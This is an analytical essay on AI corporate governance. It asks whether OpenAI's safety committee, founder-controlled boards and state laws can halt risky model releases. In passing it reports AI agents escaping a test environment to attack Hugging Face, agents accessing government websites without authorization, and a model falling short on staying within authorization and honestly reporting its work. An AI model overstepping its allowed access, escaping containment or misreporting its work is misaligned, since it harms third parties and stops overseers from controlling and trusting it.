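The memorandum doesn't make clear whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee halts it. The "effective approval right" suggests the first, while the authority to require a halt suggests the second. The contract that would settle the question is not public. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes the committee as having the final say on new models. That fits an approval rule, but a committee that can order a halt also has the final say in a sense.

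If Kolter and Christiano both wanted to stop a release and everyone attended, they would need support from members who also sit on the PBC's board (listed in the table as shared directors).

| Committee | Shared directors needed to refuse approval | Shared directors needed to order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Four: Kolter and three shared directors | 1 | 2 |
| Five: Christiano added | 1 | 1 |
| Four: Christiano replaced a shared director | 0 | 1 |

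If Christiano simply joined the existing four members, his arrival doesn't change the first of these counts. Before, Kolter and one colleague could refuse approval by splitting the committee two to two. Now the committee can't tie at full attendance, so they need a third vote, which Christiano supplies. His vote makes more difference under the halt rule. If each of the three shared directors had an independent 50% chance of supporting a halt, Kolter would have had a 50% chance of getting the votes he needed from at least two of them. With Christiano's vote, Kolter needs only one of the three, and the chance rises to 87.5%.

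The three shared directors are unlikely to vote independently, because they hear the same business arguments at the same PBC meetings. If they always vote together, they decide the outcome on a committee of five, however Kolter and Christiano vote. A single absence also makes a tie possible again.

Christiano may have more influence through his questions than through his vote. He has spent years working on the kind of evidence the committee reviews, and may persuade a shared director who would otherwise accept the executives' account. In his statement on joining, Christiano offered the committee "expertise and assistance" and did not mention votes.

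### Delays before the summer of 2026

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

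His testimony disproves the claim that the committee has never held up a model. He didn't say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed. A request that executives accept also reveals little about what would happen if they refused. The committee is not publicly known to have vetoed a release against the executives' wishes.

### The 2026 decisions as tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing but had not publicly released escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several earlier points at which OpenAI could have stepped in. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

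Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the SSC heard about these warnings at the time. If it didn't, it couldn't have used its power to order a halt in the weeks when that might have helped. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

OpenAI then paused some training and evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. On 18 August it promised new safeguards and an update to the Preparedness Framework, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. The available accounts attribute these decisions to the company and don't describe the committee's part in them.

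The committee's role in Astra's release is equally hard to establish. OpenAI began releasing the model in early September, shortly before it announced Christiano's appointment, so he could not have voted on the release. By then the company had classed Astra's cyber capabilities as critical. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for that level, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising them. The SSC could have asked OpenAI to finish the framework before releasing the model. Perhaps it examined the improvised safeguards and judged them adequate, which would be a proper use of its power. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

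Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." It is unclear from this statement who has to be confident. The SSC's approval right may well cover restarting a risky training run, which looks like an action "relating to safety and security", but that depends on the unpublished contract.

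On 28 September OpenAI announced it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between obedience and persistence, since a model that stops at every obstacle is less useful. Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither report mentions the SSC.

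The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence among these decisions that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons, but it doesn't show that the committee can force the company to do so. The executives seem to have made the decision themselves, and they may have had other reasons too, since another incident would have been embarrassing a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

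### Why critics doubt the committee

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony about two requested delays weakens that argument, although two is few for a company that releases models so often.

The overlap between the boards is a more lasting problem. A director who sits on both must disregard the PBC's finances when voting on safety but consider them in most other business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI's remedy is to train the directors on their duties every year, and the PBC's own compliance chief helps provide that training.

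Not For Private Gain adds that six of the ten directors before Christiano had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

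Even directors who sit only on the Foundation's board face some financial pressure. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Delaying a release might therefore cost the charity money it could spend on curing diseases. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore stockholders' interests, but it is harder for them to ignore money that would fund the mission.

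Critics also object to the secrecy. OpenAI has published neither the contract on the approval right nor the 2024 consent that defines the committee's authority. When OpenAI restructured, it didn't answer a request for details on how it would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A committee that reviews security flaws can't publish them all, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the documents that define its powers.

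Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial gave critics another reason to worry. Asked about safety research staff, Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The researchers do work at the PBC, but he didn't mention that the Foundation is supposed to check whether the PBC ensures safety.

### What the committee's defenders can say

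The committee has a firmer legal basis than OpenAI's board had in 2023. It can stop one release without dismissing the chief executive, so it needn't provoke a staff revolt like the one that undid the board's vote against Altman. Aprill thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" in 2025, provided that the committee could hire staff. He also warned that the commitments could prove to be just words.

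State oversight gives those words some force. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The attorneys general can also act if Foundation directors neglect their duties, for instance by allowing a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants and accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

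No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem found at every major lab, and that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, California had not got the information it wanted from regular meetings. California sued four months after the attack, under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit may make OpenAI more careful, but a lawsuit is too slow to replace a committee that can act before a release.

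Defenders can also argue that the veto influences executives before any vote. Executives who expect the SSC to reject a model have good reason to fix it first or not submit it, so if the veto works well, the committee will rarely need to use it. Kolter's account of delays caused by requests for data alone fits this explanation, as does his remark that nobody pushed back.

However, a committee that approves whatever it receives would also have few vetoes to report. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, executives may have anticipated the SSC's response, or the SSC may have played no part in the decision. To tell which, one would need to know what the executives planned before they heard from the committee and whether they changed the plan afterwards. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the committee's decisions on important releases,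 which would let the states check what happened.

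## What a safety majority on the board cannot secure

When a company has a safety-focused majority on its board, it is tempting to conclude that it will make safe decisions. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The decision reaches the board.
2. The directors know enough to judge it.
3. They vote to stop when they should.
4. The company obeys.
5. The directors keep their seats long enough for the decision to last.
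6. Rivals do not cancel the gain.

A majority mostly helps with the vote. Suppose each of the other five premises holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it did. All five then hold 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and even perfect voting cannot raise the overall chance above that. With four safety-focused directors on a board of seven, each holding firm independently 90% of the time, the vote succeeds 66% of the time and all six premises hold 39% of the time. With six such directors, all six premises hold 58% of the time. The 90% is only an illustration, but after the first spare vote or two, a company gains more from making the other premises more likely to hold than from adding another safety-focused director.

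### Whether the directors get to decide

Delaware law does not require a board to approve a launch, and OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from outside the company. An internal rule can require board approval for releases, but some dangers arise earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased and in testing at OpenAI, so a board that voted only on releases would not have voted on them.

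A better rule would also cover risky training runs, tests and internal use. But part-time directors cannot approve every experiment, so employees have to decide which ones to send to the board. They can misjudge this, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done before that attack.

Adding safety-focused directors does not give a board more information if all the directors get it from the same executives. Those executives may have missed a flaw that nobody thought to test for, and outsiders would struggle to catch such a mistake. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

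Well-informed directors may still vote for a release that turns out badly. A mandate to weigh AI's risks does not set a level of risk at which a director must refuse a release. Paul Christiano considered the risk of losing control of AI unacceptably high and still joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A director could reasonably approve a risky model because a delay would leave a less careful company in the lead. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by setting limits in advance and having directors vote on whether a model has crossed them. But limits written before a model exists may not cover the danger it poses.

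### Whether a halt lasts

In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors undid the board's legally valid decision to dismiss a popular chief executive. A halt to one release should be easier for them to accept, and Zico Kolter testified that nobody at OpenAI resisted the delays his committee requested. But staff and investors might resist repeated or long delays.

Google's difficulties in 2026 give some idea of what a company risks by delaying a model. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, its intended flagship model, missed three release dates. In one week in June, Google also lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, a co-inventor of the protein-structure model AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers blamed the departures on aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind on coding benchmarks and the chance to own shares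 in rivals before they listed. Nolan does not attribute Google's delays to safety, but a company that delayed for safety could lose people for the same reasons.

Directors also need to stay in office. No legal protection for their seats blocks every way of removing or outvoting them, and none prevents them from resigning under pressure.

Whether rivals can cancel the benefit of holding back a model depends on the kind of danger. If the model has a flaw of its own, such as a tendency to break out of tests, holding it back removes that danger whatever other companies do. If the danger is a skill that anyone could buy, such as finding weaknesses in software, and a rival starts selling it three months later, the benefit is limited to those three months. That delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair the software. But the company that waited may lose customers and researchers to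 the rival, and then have less influence over how the industry handles the next model. A board cannot make competitors hold back their models, though it can tell its executives to share evidence of a danger with them.

### Companies where founders outvote everyone

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, a safety majority on the board could last only as long as the founders tolerated it. SpaceX is included because it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026.

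| Company | Controlling holders | Share of the vote | Could the board dismiss the chief executive against their wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 61% | Yes, but he could replace the directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% together | Yes, but they could replace the directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82% | No |

The figure for Meta comes from PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution asking the company to adopt one vote per share. If a majority of Meta's directors voted to hold back a model, one of them could well have cast the deciding vote. But Zuckerberg could replace enough directors to reverse the decision, so that vote would decide the outcome within the board but would not bind him. Outside investors cannot prevent this. They put several proposals to Meta's annual meeting in May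 2026, and all of them failed, as Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* reported.

Page and Brin together control Alphabet, Google's parent. According to a similar resolution, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, they have 52% of the vote while owning less than 11% of the stock, because their Class B shares carry ten votes each. No one can outvote them when they agree, but neither has a majority alone, so the other stockholders would decide if the two disagreed about a director. The ballot for Alphabet's June 2026 meeting included a proposal on the board's oversight of AI, according to Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company boards. All ten shareholder proposals failed, including that one, which would have received only about 48% of the vote even if every other stockholder had supported it.

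Musk has the firmest control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before its share offering took effect, estimated that he would hold more than 82% of the votes after the offering. His Class B shares have ten votes each and, voting as a separate class, elect a majority of the board. His majority of the overall vote lets him elect the remaining directors.

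In most companies with a dominant founder, the board can dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder can then replace the directors. At SpaceX, only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, according to Sherwood News' *SpaceX filings show that no one can fire Elon Musk*. Fortune (2026) reported that pension funds objected in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

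The Council of Institutional Investors warned SpaceX that Class B holders would elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed (CII, 2026). Musk could therefore sell nearly all his shares and still choose most of the board. Anthropic's founders also hold a vote that outside investors cannot outnumber, through Founder LLC, but it does not elect the majority of Anthropic's board.

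A safety-focused director at these companies can still ask questions, persuade the founder or resign publicly. Founder control can help safety, since a founder could withhold a profitable model without fearing impatient investors. But it would protect a reckless founder equally well, and the directors could not restrain that founder for long.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, tried to limit Google's control by contract. 9to5Google, relying on an article in the magazine *1843* that cited an unnamed source, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement signed before the sale. The agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created and barred Google from taking over the lab's intellectual property unilaterally. The ethics board's membership was secret, but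 all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be on it.

If this account is accurate, the ethics board had an unusually strong power on paper, but the agreement behind it was hard to enforce. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled one party to the contract and could choose the managers of the other. No outside body is known to have had the right to enforce the agreement. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee rests partly on an agreement with California's attorney general, whom OpenAI does not control.

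DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work. Such a board might catch a harmful project, but its members would be judging their own employer's plans.

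In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change, and that DeepMind had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Several engineers told Nolan they feared that the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. That autonomy would not by itself let DeepMind refuse a release, and neither account mentions a right to do so.

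According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis has now called for a standards body within the US government to govern companies that build the most advanced models. It would resemble FINRA, the organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The post does not say that DeepMind's history changed his mind, but a government body would be independent of Google, unlike the ethics board.

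### Checks that do not need a director's vote

Several outside checks now exist or are about to start. They differ in who must act and what that person can force a company to do.

| Check | Who must act | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts whom the company admits | Only the access the company has agreed to |
| White House accord | The company, its auditor and a board committee | Nothing in law |
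| Illinois's audit law | The company and its auditor | An audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer and state officials | Published safety rules and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | An employee who sees a danger | Protection from retaliation |

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside a company and see its models before the public does. Dario Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to using them on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could report on a model to directors without going through management first. However, the evaluators could not halt a release, and the company could end the arrangement. Their independence would therefore depend on easily overlooked terms, such as whether they can publish a disagreement and whether the company can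 dismiss them without giving a reason.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that they had agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The committee is a particularly weak check at Meta, where Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on the board.

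Illinois's audit law requires the audits that companies only promise under the accord, so a company cannot drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient. Audits are most useful for checking whether a company followed its own rules. If those rules are too loose, the company may pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are trivial for the largest developers, so embarrassment may deter them more than the fines. Developers also have to report an incident only after it happens, although the report may prevent the next one.

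California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law gives less protection to employees in other jobs who notice the same danger.

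SB 53 strengthens boards by requiring large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not show it to that person. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's directors in secret. A risk specialist there now has a lawful way to warn the board without going through the chief executive. But a report may take up to three months to reach the directors, which can be too late when a release is days away.

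### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in *The Economist* that governments had to regulate AI companies. They concluded from their experience on OpenAI's board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They regarded OpenAI as a favourable test of self-governance because it was set up to put its mission before profit. If its board could not hold the company to that mission, boards with ordinary duties to investors would probably do worse.

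OpenAI is only one case, and its directors made avoidable mistakes, so their failure does not prove that a better-prepared board would have lost. Toner and McCauley also lost their seats in the dispute, but their argument does not depend only on that week's events. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a more general mechanism, *amoral drift*, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*.

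Suppose a careful AI company's shares are worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to drop its safety tests offers $110. Most stockholders would rather keep the tests than gain $10 a share. But each small holder knows that their own decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds, so selling brings them $10 a share and has almost no effect on safety. If they all reason this way, the bidder wins, even though the same stockholders would have voted the change down. Like the committee members in Dal Bó's model, no holder feels responsible for the outcome because none expects to decide it.

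*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and expresses doubt that their unusual structures can prevent the drift. Anthropic's special share classes block the takeover in the example because buying ordinary shares does not bring control of the board. But Anthropic still needs money, computing power and staff, and a company can drift through hundreds of small decisions without changing owners.

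Toner was more specific in September 2024, when she told a US Senate subcommittee that she supported transparency requirements, outside audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Several of these measures would help directors as well as officials, so her position still left a role for boards.

The best argument for public rules is that they apply to every company in a jurisdiction. Anthropic's directors cannot stop Meta from releasing a similar model, but a law can bind both companies. It can also bind a founder who has 82% of the votes. A national law would still not cover foreign developers, and a regulator can be as poorly informed or as open to pressure as a director.

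### Why outside rules still need someone inside

Defenders of boards reply that directors see more than state officials do and can act faster. California's case against OpenAI supports this argument, because the state sued months after the attack on Hugging Face and says its subpoenas produced little. A director can ask for the company's records and an emergency meeting the same day. None of the three state laws gives an official a routine vote on a model before its release.

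Directors can also respond to dangers that no legislature foresaw. OpenAI's own framework had no safeguards ready for Astra's hacking abilities, and a statute written a year or two earlier would hardly have been more precise. A law can require a company to manage catastrophic risk, but when a strange test result comes in, somebody has to decide whether to stop a training run. An evaluator or employee who finds the problem needs to reach a person with the authority to stop the run.

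The argument works well for OpenAI's safety committee, which can order a halt, and less well for a board that learns about releases only after they happen. It is weakest at a company like Meta, whose founder can replace the directors. If a risk specialist there used the SB 53 channel to report a dangerous model, the warning would reach directors who could hold the model back only as long as Zuckerberg allowed it. The employee could also write to California's attorney general, whom Zuckerberg cannot replace.
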